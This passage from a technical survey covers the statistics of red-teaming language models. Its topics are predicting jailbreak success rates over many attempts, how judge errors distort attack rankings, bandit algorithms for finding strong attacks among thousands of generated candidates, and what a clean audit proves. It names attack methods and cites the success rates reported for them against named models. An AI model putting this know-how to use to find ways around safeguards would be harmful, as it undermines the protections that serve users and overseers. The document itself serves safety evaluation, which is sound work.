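If 40% of requests resist 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted share that resists 1,000 is 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 16%, so the predicted ASR@1000 is about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of three attacks, two targets and two judges. They sampled 10,000 responses per request to establish the true curves, then gave the estimator 100 of them. Its predictions of ASR@1000 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. The 1.66 is the average of the 12 results in the paper's main table, although the introduction gives 1.25. The largest error was about six points, when the estimator predicted 82.5% and the true figure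 was 88.6%.

The fitted parameters also help explain why, in the same experiments against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM did better than random changes to the text at one attempt but fell behind by the fifteenth. With one of the judges, the fitted distributions imply one-attempt success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the random changes. But ADV-LLM had almost no chance of success on many requests, so its α was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the random changes. At 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM had succeeded on 75% of requests and the random changes on 93%.

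SABER needs some repeats of each request to estimate how widely the success rates vary, so spending a query on a new request is no longer always better than repeating an earlier one. With about 800 queries, ten attempts on each of 80 requests gave an average error of 3.0 points. Twenty attempts on each of 40 requests gave 3.5, and five attempts on each of 159 gave 3.4.

### When the prediction fails

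A Beta distribution gives no probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so SABER always predicts that success approaches 100% as N grows. The narrow attack from the start of this section breaks this assumption. After 100 attempts per request, the fitted α would be about 0.04, and the anchored estimator would predict an ASR@1000 of about 37%, although the attack can never exceed 30%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate share π of unbreakable requests, which caps ASR@N at 1 − π. But π is hard to estimate from 100 attempts per request, because a request with a success rate of one in 10,000 will almost always fail all 100, just as an unbreakable one would.

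The Beta model passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, but failing the test is not a reliable sign of large prediction errors. The two combinations that clearly failed had errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 points, while the largest error came from a borderline case.

SABER also assumes that attempts on the same request are independent. This fails for an attack that learns from the target's refusals, since its tenth attempt may be better than its first. It fails as well for an attack with a fixed list of prompts against a deterministic target. And α describes one attack, one target, one test set and one judge. An auditor can't carry it over to a patched model. (Forecasting rare failures across a large number of different requests is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

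### Comparing the same quantity

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, which statisticians call estimands, and they must be valid measurements of those quantities. They compare the first condition to a clinical trial, where higher two-year survival on a new drug than three-year survival on an old one would not show that the new drug is better.

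Some red-teaming papers compare attacks that were given different numbers of attempts. One reported that its attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests, while a rival, GCG, succeeded on 31%. Generation Exploitation was counted as successful on a request if the best of 392 responses was a success, while GCG was allowed one response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time.

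Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with 49 responses at each of 49 sampling settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because the success rate on more requests increased from almost zero to a slightly higher level, even though it fell on many others.

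Repeating an unaltered request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks allowed about 50 attempts per attack but only one per unaltered request. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave each of the 160 unaltered requests 50 attempts on Llama 2 7B, at a temperature of 2.0, 83% succeeded. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. An auditor can easily add the unaltered request to the attack library as another arm with the same number of attempts. If an attack doesn't beat that arm, its success may be due to the retries.

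The second condition, validity, can fail before any attack runs. The test set in that earlier comparison included a request for tips on using adult dating apps among its supposedly harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of its ten requests about political activities, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. An attack can rank highly on such a set by succeeding on requests that the target had no reason to refuse.

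### What an imperfect judge costs

Even with good requests, the auditor sees only the judge's scores. Let t be the judge's true-positive rate, the share of real successes that it scores as successes, and f its false-positive rate, the share of failures that it scores as successes. If an attack's true success rate is p, Chouldechova and colleagues give its expected observed rate as

t × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (t − f) × p.

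If t and f are the same for two attacks, f cancels when the auditor subtracts one observed rate from the other, so the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by t − f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, every gap shrinks to 80% of its true size. The number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it rises by about 56% (1/0.8² ≈ 1.56).

This calculation ignores how the errors affect the variance. For attacks that succeed about half the time, the effect is negligible. For weaker attacks, false positives push the observed rates towards 50% and make the results noisier. The table shows how many queries per attack are needed to rank a pair correctly 95% of the time.

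| True success rates | Perfect judge | Judge with t = 0.9, f = 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 and 0.475 | 540 | 844 | 56% |
| 0.20 and 0.15 (A and B) | 311 | 616 | 98% |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 800 | 8,400 | more than tenfold |

In the last row, the stronger attack has an observed success rate of 11.6%, but about five in six of those successes are false positives. A judge accurate enough to compare strong attacks can therefore be almost useless for comparing attacks on a well-defended target.

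Equal errors leave the ranking unchanged on average, but they can make comparisons with a fixed limit wrong. With this judge, attacks E and F from the eight-attack example have a true rate of 5% but an expected observed rate of 14%. An auditor with a limit of 12% would report six attacks above it instead of two. If the auditor knows t and f, they can convert the limit as well. A true rate of 12% corresponds to an observed rate of 19.6%, which again separates A and B from the rest.

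### When the judge favours one attack

Judge errors can reverse the ranking of two attacks if the error rates differ between them. Suppose A's true success rate is 20% and B's is 15%. The judge detects 90% of real successes for both, but its false-positive rate is 2% for A and 10% for B. A's observed rate is then 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 19.6%, and B's is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 22.0%. B appears stronger about 77% of the time with 300 queries per attack, and about 99% of the time with 3,000.

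More queries only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. A stopping rule with 95% confidence does not prevent this, because its guarantee applies to the judge's scores and not to the real outcomes. In this example, B ranks first by the judge's scores once the judge's false-positive rate on B passes about 7%.

Differences of this size occur in practice. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models, using 50 requests. They scored the responses with a trained classifier, a language model following a published scoring guide, and a keyword check that counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. An attack that translates requests into less common languages scored 96.0% with the keyword check, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the language model. It ranked first with the keyword check and the classifier, but last with the language model.

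The researchers then read the final responses from one target and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. But the classifier was stricter than the language model on DeepInception, giving it a success rate of 0% compared with the language model's 37.3%. Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, and the researchers had no independent labels for the individual responses.

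*MT-JailBench* provides a second case, with multi-turn attacks. The table compares each attack's success rate against GPT-4o under the attack's own judge with its rate when three judges all had to agree.

| Attack | Own judge | All three judges |
|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 49.1% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 72.6% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% |

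CoA falls from first to third and FITD from third to last. *MT-JailBench* attributes the largest drops to permissive judges that score responses only as success or failure. Requiring unanimity also rejects some real successes, so the figures in the last column may be too low.

The same problem affects comparisons between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two targets, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The expected observed success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's true and false positive rates, t and f, are 0.90 and 0.30 on the first target and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. Reporting a judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to support a comparison between targets.

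### False positives add up over many attempts

A judge's false positives inflate the observed ASR more when each request gets many attempts. If the target never complies and the judge has an independent 1% chance of scoring each response as a success, the observed ASR@N is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 18% at 20 attempts and 63% at 100. With this judge, the narrow attack's observed ASR@20 would be about 43%, which is 13 points too high. At 1,000 attempts, nearly every attack would seem to work on nearly every request.

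Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of 50 unaltered requests. With one response per request, neither the keyword check nor the language-model judge found any successes. With 100, the keyword check reported success on every request and the language-model judge on half of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The 50% still suggests that one refusal is weak evidence of safety, but part of it may come from picking the highest-scoring of 100 responses. The 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues measured at a temperature of 2.0 should be read with the same caution, because high temperatures tend to make text less coherent.

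If the auditor stops testing a request at the first success, a false positive from the judge means they never learn whether a later attempt would really have worked. A second check before stopping avoids this.

### Checking the judge by hand

When successes are rare, the remedy that takes the least work is to have people review every apparent success. For A and B with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, accurate reviewers would remove all the false positives and leave observed rates of 18% and 13.5%. Ranking the two attacks would then take about 353 queries per attack instead of 616, plus about 170 reviews in total.

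*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 mentioned earlier, describes an independent second check of every apparent success among hundreds of thousands of attempts. AI4I (2026), whose security lab built the study's toolkit, reports that fixed-template attacks had a confirmed success rate of at most 0.2% in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model, or at most about 100 successes per model. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would have added about 500 false successes per model.

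Reviewing apparent successes doesn't reveal the real successes that the judge missed. If the judge misses more of them for one attack than for another, the ranking can still be wrong, as DeepInception's score of zero with the classifier suggests. The auditor therefore also needs human labels for a random sample of apparent failures from each attack. These samples may need to be large. With t = 0.9, only about 2.7% of A's apparent failures are really successes, so a sample of 300 would contain about eight.

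Once the auditor has estimates of t and f for an attack, solving the earlier formula for p gives the corrected success rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (t − f).

In the example where B seemed stronger, this correction turns 19.6% and 22.0% back into 20% and 15%. But errors in the estimated judge error rates carry over into the corrected rates. If the auditor estimates B's false-positive rate from 300 human-labelled failures, that estimate has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which by itself gives B's corrected rate a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The auditor has to include this uncertainty in the final interval, and extra queries to the target won't reduce it.

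Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and each attack. With a large library, this is practical only for the leading attacks. Timm and colleagues' staff, for instance, labelled 600 responses, fewer than one for each of the 1,500 variants. A sensible plan is to label a few responses from every family of similar attacks before eliminating any, in case the judge fails completely on one family, and to save most of the labelling for the last few attacks remaining.

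Using several automated judges can reduce the need for human labels. If three judges each have t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and make independent errors, a majority vote raises t to 0.972 and lowers f to 0.028. Ranking A above B then takes about 377 queries with each attack. Counting a success only when all three judges agree raises this to about 456, because it rejects too many real successes. Judges that share a weakness, such as mistaking a translation for an answer, will make the same errors, and voting won't correct them, so a sample labeled by humans is still needed.

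A clear definition of success also makes judges more consistent. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) describes two judges that scored the same 14,560 runs of prompt-injection attacks. They reported full success in 5.6% and 5.3% of runs, but partial compliance in 2.0% and 7.3%. Counting both outcomes as success would raise the rates to 7.6% and 12.6%. Judges can disagree about individual runs even when their totals are similar, so the auditor should compare their verdicts run by run and have a person review the disputed ones.

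## Auditing with more candidate attacks than queries

Most of the methods so far assume the auditor can try every attack at least a few times. An auditor who uses a language model to write attacks may have thousands of candidates and too few queries to try each one even once. Suppose the model has written 10,000 candidates and the auditor has 3,000 queries. One percent of the candidates are strong and succeed on 20% of requests, and the rest never succeed. The auditor wants to find at least one strong attack.

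### Two ways to miss a strong attack

Hwang and Park designed the algorithm Box Thirding for this situation, and they divide the chance of failure into two parts. Non-inclusion means no strong attack was ever a serious candidate, usually because the auditor never tried one. Misidentification means a strong attack was a serious candidate, but unlucky results led the auditor to prefer a weaker one. With a fixed budget, testing more candidates makes non-inclusion less likely, but it leaves fewer queries for each candidate, which makes misidentification more likely.

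If 1% of candidates are strong, the chance that n randomly chosen candidates are all weak is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. If only 0.1% were strong, the auditor would need about 3,000 candidates.

Some of this risk is unavoidable. *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) considers n arms and a budget of n/2 plays. Each arm has a 1/n chance of being perfect and is otherwise worthless, and a single play shows which. For large n, at least one perfect arm exists 63% of the time, but even the best policy finds one only 39% of the time. Guha therefore compares a policy with the best result achievable on the same budget, so that a low score reflects a bad method rather than a small budget.

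### Breadth against depth

The table shows how many queries an auditor needs for a 95% chance of at least one success, depending on how many times the auditor tries each candidate. The last column gives the standard deviation of a strong attack's observed success rate after that many tries.

| Tries per candidate | Candidates | Total queries | Error in a strong attack's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 40 points |
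| 2 | 830 | 1,660 | 28 points |
| 5 | 444 | 2,220 | 18 points |
| 10 | 334 | 3,340 | 13 points |
| 20 | 302 | 6,040 | 9 points |

Trying each candidate only once finds a success with the fewest queries because every failure makes a candidate less likely to be strong. A new candidate has a 1% chance of being strong. That chance falls to 0.8% after one failure and 0.1% after ten, so a new candidate is always the better choice for the next query.

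But trying each candidate once reveals only the average success rate across candidates. For example, if 15 of 1,500 candidates work 20% of the time, the auditor should expect three successes, the same number as if all 1,500 work 0.2% of the time. Trying more candidates once each can't distinguish these cases, so the auditor has to try some candidates again.

### Screening in two stages

Retesting matters even more if weak attacks sometimes succeed. If they succeed 1% of the time, an auditor who tries 1,500 attacks once each can expect about three successes from strong attacks and 15 from weak ones, so an attack that has succeeded once has only a 17% chance of being strong. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would cause much the same problem, although a person could catch the false positives by reading the 18 flagged responses.

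In a two-stage design, the auditor tries many candidates once and then retests only those that succeeded. If the auditor sends 30 new queries with each of the 18 that succeeded and keeps any attack with at least three new successes, a strong attack passes 96% of the time and a weak one 0.3% of the time. The whole audit takes about 2,040 queries and has a 94% chance of finding a strong attack and about a 5% chance of also keeping a weak one. Sending 30 queries with every candidate would cover only 68 candidates on the same budget, and half the time none of them would be strong.

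Thirty queries are too few for a precise estimate, so an attack that passes still needs a second measurement on fresh requests, as any winning attack does.

A two-stage audit approximates a fully sequential rule, under which the auditor always queries the candidate most likely to be strong. A candidate that fails its first query is less likely to be strong than an untried one. But a candidate that succeeds on its first query would have to fail 15 times in a row before an untried one was more likely to be strong.

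Theorists know this as the most biased coin problem, which Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012) posed in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*. A bag holds infinitely many coins, a share α of which are "heavy" and land heads more often than the others. The player has to find a heavy coin with as few flips as possible. If the player knows α and both probabilities of heads, the expected number of flips is at most

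16/gap² × { (1 − α)/α + log[(1 − α)(1 − δ)/(αδ)] },

where δ is the permitted chance of error. The first term in the braces is mostly the cost of searching, and the second is the cost of being sure. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, they are 99 and 7.5. Cutting δ to 0.1% raises the total by only 4%, so an auditor who has paid for the search should not economise on confirming the result.

Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, studied the case where the player doesn't know these quantities. Their adaptive algorithms need a number of flips of order log(1/δ)/(α × gap²), apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that flipping every coin the same number of times takes more flips. The number needed grows faster by a factor of log(1/α) even with the best choice of flips per coin, and by a factor of up to 1/α with a poor choice.

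### The share of strong attacks matters more than their number

The bag of coins is a simple case of the infinitely many-armed bandit, which Carpentier and Valko (2015) describe in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*. At each step, the learner either samples a known arm again or draws a new one, whose average reward comes from a "reservoir" distribution. In an audit, the reservoir is the distribution of success rates among the attacks the generator writes.

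The size of the library then hardly matters. If 1% of candidates are strong, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including a strong one, whether the generator has written 10,000 or ten million. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* proves more generally that if m of n arms are good and all lead the rest by the same gap, finding one takes on the order of (n/m)/gap² samples, up to logarithmic factors.

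The algorithm in Pilliat's *Adaptive Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (2025) reaches the same rate without being given the share of good arms or their success rates. Halving the share doubles the number of queries required. However large the gap, the auditor needs at least about 1/share queries to come across a good arm. The guarantee applies only when the budget exceeds the basic formula by a factor of more than a billion, so it shows how the required number of queries grows but can't be used to set a budget.

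The auditor saves queries only when finding a good arm. To prove that no other arm is much better, the auditor has to try every candidate at least once, because any untried one might be far stronger. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* illustrates the difference with 9,061 captions from *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest, in which readers vote on how funny each caption is. LUCB, an algorithm that certifies its choice, needed several million votes to establish that its caption was within about 32 percentage points of the best. An algorithm that had to find a good caption but not certify it used a small fraction of those votes.

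An auditor who has found a strong attack can therefore report its success rate but can't say that it is the strongest in the library. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (Aziz, Anderton and colleagues, 2018) sets a more modest goal, which is to find an arm whose average reward is close to that of the top fraction α of the reservoir. A random sample of 299 candidates has a 95% chance of including at least one of the generator's top 1%, whatever the success rates are. An auditor who then measures all 299 well enough can claim to have found an attack about as strong as the top 1%.

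### Promote, defer or discard

Box Thirding doesn't require the budget or the share of strong attacks as inputs. It sorts candidates into boxes that hold three each. A new candidate gets one query and enters a box at level 0. When a box is full, the algorithm compares the three observed success rates.

- It promotes the best of the three to the next level and gives it more queries: two at level 1, three at level 2, six at level 3 and so on, growing by a factor of about 1.73 per level before rounding up.
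- It defers the middle one, which gets no new queries and moves to another box at the same level, to face other deferred candidates.
- It discards the worst.

Box Thirding promotes a third of the candidates at each level at the first comparison, a ninth at the second, and so on, which adds up to half. It therefore eliminates candidates at about the same rate as Sequential Halving, but it can keep adding new ones until the queries run out. It then recommends the best candidate at the highest level.

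Hwang and Park call an arm part of the candidate set if the algorithm could recommend it under some possible results. With six queries, for example, Box Thirding tries three attacks once each, the best of them twice more, and a fourth attack once. The fourth can't reach level 1 before the queries run out, so the candidate set contains only three of the four attacks tried.

The data-poor condition holds when the candidate set is no larger than the number of arms that aren't good enough, so every arm in the set could be a bad one. In a library of 10,000 attacks, 100 of them strong, it holds until the candidate set exceeds 9,900. The condition depends on the algorithm as well as the budget, because some algorithms consider more candidates than others with the same number of queries.

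### What the bound guarantees

Let N be the number of arms, c₀ the size of the candidate set and N_ε the number of arms within ε of the best. Hwang and Park prove that

chance of non-inclusion ≤ exp(−c₀ × N_ε/N).

For 299 candidates and a 1% share, this gives 5%, consistent with the direct calculation. Under Box Thirding, c₀ grows in proportion to the budget T, as it does when the auditor tries as many candidates as possible.

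The bound on misidentification is much weaker. The proof limits the total chance of ending up with an arm more than ε below the best to about

exp(−C × T × N_{ε/2}/N) + exp(−C × T × ε²/N),

where C is an unspecified constant. The theorem as printed keeps only the smaller of the two terms, but a sum can't be smaller than its larger term, and the paper's appendix uses the correct version. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so ε² is below 1, while N_{ε/2} is at least 1 because it counts the best arm itself. The second term is therefore always the larger. If the auditor has no more queries than candidates and ε is 0.1, its exponent is at most C/100, which guarantees almost nothing unless C is very large. The case for Box Thirding with so few queries therefore rests on experiments.

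### The caption test

Hwang and Park tested the algorithm on another caption contest, with 5,513 captions and 10,000 simulated ratings. They varied the noise in the ratings and repeated each test 1,000 times. Without noise, a single rating reveals a caption's true quality, and uniform sampling did best because it considered the most captions, with Box Thirding close behind. As noise increased, uniform sampling did worse, while Box Thirding continued to do well. Box Thirding also had the lowest simple regret when ratings were scored 0 or 1, as in an audit.

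An audit in which almost every query fails is harder. In the example of 10,000 candidates, all three attacks in a new box fail their first query 99.4% of the time, so the algorithm ranks them arbitrarily and discards one. A strong attack fails its first query 80% of the time, and its chance of promotion is then only about half. Hwang and Park also note that the current version discards earlier results when it promotes an arm. A strong attack that reaches level 1 through a success fails both of its next queries 64% of the time, and then looks no better than an attack that has never worked. An auditor who uses Box Thirding should keep all the results and properly retest any attack that has succeeded before discarding it.

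### Halving a random subset

A simpler option is to run Sequential Halving on a random subset of the library. With 299 candidates and 3,000 queries, it runs nine rounds of about 333 queries, so each candidate gets one query in the first round, two in the second and four in the third. It eliminates half the candidates after the first round, when almost all have failed their only query. Even if the auditor reuses earlier results, each strong attack has only about a 44% chance of surviving the early rounds, and the audit ends with a strong attack about 74% of the time. If weak attacks never succeed, trying 1,500 candidates once each does better with half the queries.

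Halving removes candidates too slowly here. After the first round it keeps 150 of them, although on average fewer than one has shown any sign of working. Halving suits a library in which success rates are spread out, so that even a few queries give some information about every candidate.

The auditor must also choose the subset's size. A small subset may contain no strong attack, while a large one leaves few queries for each candidate, and the best size depends on the unknown share of strong attacks. Bracketing avoids the choice by running several subsets, or brackets, side by side. Zhao and colleagues combine it with Sequential Halving. Their algorithm starts with a bracket of two random candidates and opens brackets of 4, 8, 16 and so on as the budget grows. It divides new queries equally among the open brackets and recommends the best of their winners.

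In their test on a contest with 5,969 captions, the recommended caption averaged about 11 points below the best after 4,000 ratings, compared with 18 points for an earlier bracketing method. But after 3,000 queries there are nine brackets, and the six smallest, with at most 64 candidates each, have used about 77% of the queries. A random group of 64 contains a strong attack less than half the time. Hwang and Park calculate that the candidate set under bracketing grows only in proportion to T/(log T)², so it falls further behind Box Thirding's as the budget grows.

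Box Thirding also did better than bracketing in their experiments with larger budgets. With 1,024 captions and 10,240 ratings, its average simple regret was 2.7 points, compared with 15.3 for bracketing. A version of Sequential Halving that was given the budget in advance reached 2.0. An auditor usually knows the budget, so the main advantage of Box Thirding and bracketing, that they can be stopped at any time, may not matter much.

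### When candidates resemble each other

Generated attacks are often variations on a few ideas. If similar attacks have similar success rates, the auditor can pool their results, which reduces the effective number of arms. Suppose the 10,000 candidates fall into 100 families of 100, and all attacks in a family have the same success rate. The auditor then has 30 queries per family instead of 0.3 per candidate. A strong family will succeed about six times in 30, while a family with a 1% success rate will usually not succeed at all.

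*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang et al., 2024) uses best-arm identification to choose among prompts for ordinary tasks. It either groups prompts with similar meanings or predicts a prompt's score from its features, much as a contextual bandit does. With more prompts than queries, its methods beat comparable methods by 16% to 45% on average. The paper did not test attacks, and small changes in wording may matter more when the target is trained to refuse.

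If the families don't separate strong attacks from weak ones, the auditor can lose strong attacks without noticing. Suppose the 100 strong attacks are spread over ten families, each with ten strong attacks and 90 that never work. Each family's pooled success rate is then 2%. An auditor who keeps families with at least three successes in 30 queries would drop such a family about 98% of the time, and with it ten strong attacks, most of them never tried. More queries per family would only confirm that its average is low.

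Similarity can also make a sample less varied than it looks. The figure of 299 assumes each candidate is an independent draw. If the generator writes attacks in batches of ten near-copies, 299 consecutive outputs amount to about 30 independent draws, and the chance of including a strong attack falls from 95% to 26%. The auditor can avoid this by picking candidates at random from the whole library, provided the library contains many batches.

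An auditor who isn't sure the families are well chosen can use them for part of the budget and spend the rest on random candidates from the whole library. In the example, trying 1,500 random candidates once each has a 95% chance of producing a success from a strong attack, regardless of how the auditor grouped the candidates. The other 1,500 queries can go to retests and to the families that look most promising.

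## What an audit that finds no successful attack has shown

An audit can also end without a single success. If an attack's true success rate is p, the chance that n independent queries all fail is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1%, this chance drops below 5% at n = 299. An auditor who sees 299 failures in a row can therefore state with 95% confidence that the attack works on fewer than 1% of requests. After n failures, the upper bound is

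1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to published test sets. AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result gives an upper bound of 0.57%. But if the true rate is 0.1%, the test will still come back clean 59% of the time.

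Unlike the anytime-valid intervals for success rates, this bound doesn't have to be wider to allow for repeated checks. An auditor can wrongly claim "below 1%" only if the attack's first 299 queries all fail, however often they check the results. But the auditor has to give up the claim after any success. A rule that allows one success takes 473 queries, and the auditor has to choose it in advance.

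### Clearing fifty attacks

Suppose that fifty attacks each have a true success rate of exactly 1%, and the auditor sends 299 queries with each. Each attack has a 5% chance of never succeeding, so there is a 92% chance that the auditor wrongly clears at least one. To keep that chance below 5%, the auditor can allow each attack a 0.1% chance of being wrongly cleared. This takes 688 queries per attack, or 34,400 in all, and gives fifty upper bounds that hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

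A single claim about all the attacks requires fewer queries. If the auditor claims only that all fifty attacks have success rates below 1%, and does so only when every query fails, then 299 queries per attack are enough, or 14,950 in all. If the claim is false, at least one attack has a rate of 1% or more, and that attack has at most a 5% chance of failing 299 times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard of validity for AI agents that evaluators test on the successive steps of a dangerous task.

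If the auditor runs all fifty attacks on the same 299 random requests and none succeeds, the result also shows that their joint reach is below 1%. But a single success rules out the all-or-nothing claim, while the larger design still gives a bound for each of the other attacks.

Jain and colleagues didn't record prices, but judging by their logs, a model call used about 4,160 tokens. Each attempt took two calls, one to the attacker model and one to the target, so at an assumed $5 per million tokens, an attempt costs about 4.2 cents.

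| Limit | Queries for one attack | Fifty attacks, one all-or-nothing claim | Fifty attacks, a bound for each | Cost of a bound for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 | 34,400 | $1,400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 | 345,250 | $14,400 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,497,800 | 3,453,750 | $144,000 |

These costs leave out judging, which took more than half of the spending in the AutoRISE runs. At 28 seconds per attempt, estimated from the same logs, the largest audit would take about three years if attempts ran one at a time, or 11 days with a hundred running in parallel.

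The auditor may run out of requests before running out of money. Timm and colleagues had 72 requests per risk domain, and 72 failed attempts support only the claim that the attack success rate is below 4.1%.

### Why adaptive allocation saves almost nothing

Adaptive methods save queries by moving them from weak attacks to strong ones. When every query fails, the results give no reason to prefer one attack to another.

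An argument that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use for the steps of a task also applies to a library of attacks. Suppose no attack ever works, and an adaptive auditor sends an average of m queries with attack C before clearing the library. If C actually worked 1% of the time, the auditor would still see only failures, and clear the library, with probability at least 0.99^m. Keeping that probability below 5% takes an m of about 299. The same holds for every other attack, so no adaptive method can do noticeably better than splitting the queries evenly.

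An elimination method does worse. The table shows the bounds when the auditor runs Sequential Halving with 34,400 queries on fifty attacks and every query fails. The auditor's list also contains ten untested attacks. The bounds hold simultaneously for all fifty tested attacks with 95% confidence.

| Number of attacks | Outcome | Queries with each | Upper bound for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | reached the last round | 5,902 | 0.12% |
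| 2 | dropped after round 5 | 3,036 | 0.23% |
| 3 | dropped after round 4 | 1,603 | 0.43% |
| 6 | dropped after round 3 | 784 | 0.88% |
| 12 | dropped after round 2 | 343 | 2.0% |
| 25 | dropped after round 1 | 114 | 5.9% |
| 10 | never tried | 0 | 100% |

Only 13 attacks have a bound below 1%, while an even split of the queries would have brought the bound below 1% for all fifty. The auditor's choice of which 25 attacks to drop first was arbitrary, since all fifty had the same record. An audit report should include a table like this one, because readers couldn't tell from a total of 34,400 failures how little testing half of the library received.

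### What counts as one trial

The bound applies to the success rate as the auditor measured it. If the judge recognises only 90% of real successes, 299 apparent failures support the claim that the real success rate is below 1.1%, instead of below 1%.

A finding of no successful attack also applies only to the number of attempts the auditor allowed. Jain and colleagues ran 315 battles against Claude Opus 4.6, giving an attacker model up to 15 rounds in each. The attacker never succeeded in the first round, which by itself would support an average first-round success rate below 1%. By the fifteenth round, it had succeeded in 25 battles, or 7.9%.

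Similar requests provide less information than independent ones. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard survey formula, which divides the number of queries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 299 queries provide as much information as about 157 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1.9%. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation.

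When an expert adapts each attempt to the last response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. A failed campaign is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. It is then nine times as likely to fail against the safe model as against the unsafe one. If it would succeed 85% of the time against the safe model, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail. The auditor can estimate the success rate against an unsafe model by running the same procedure on a model with a known weakness, but Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a test.

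### Three claims about a clean record

An auditor with a clean record might want to make any of three claims:

- The attacks failed on the requests in the test.
- The same attacks would rarely work on new requests.
- No attack would work.

The claim about the tested requests is exact if the target is deterministic, but if responses are random, it covers only the responses the auditor saw. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any attack. With one deterministic response per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 random responses per request, it did so at least once for 74%. Part of that increase may come from the judge, since a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would by itself flag 63% of requests.

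The claim about new requests follows from the zero-success bound if the tested requests are a random sample of the ones that matter. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user prompts and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. But most real prompts come from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from what attackers send.

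The claim about all attacks doesn't follow from sampling. If an attack outside the library worked on every request, the audit would have produced the same record, no matter how many queries it made with the listed attacks.

In tests by Jain and colleagues on three scenarios, an attacker model that could not see its earlier attempts failed in all 36 battles, with up to 15 attempts in each. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the target's responses won 13 of 36 under the same limit. An auditor who saw only the first attacker's failures, up to 540 of them, would have learned nothing about the second.

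### Using several attackers

A team can reduce the risk of missing an attack by using more than one attacker. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Jain and colleagues reported a gain of up to 2.4 times from pooling three attacker models. In their revised paper, they reported 1.7 to 2.2 times the best single attacker's count and stated that the three together had three times the budget.

| Target | Best single attacker, 105 battles | All three attackers, 315 battles |
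|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 |

In each row, the combined count equals the sum of the three attackers' separate counts, so no two attackers found the same successful input. This is unsurprising, because the models write new text for every attempt and only exact duplicates count as the same. If the best attacker had kept its success rate for 315 battles without repeating itself, it would have found 45, 48 and 72 successful inputs. The study therefore shows that more attackers with more queries find more successful inputs, but not that pooling attackers beats using the best one on an equal budget.

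Pooling still makes sense when the auditor doesn't know which attacker is best. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest attacker against itself and GPT-5.4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly stronger than Opus when Gemini was the target. An auditor who had used only GPT-5.4 would have found three successes against Opus instead of 25.

### Forecasting failures that the audit was too small to see

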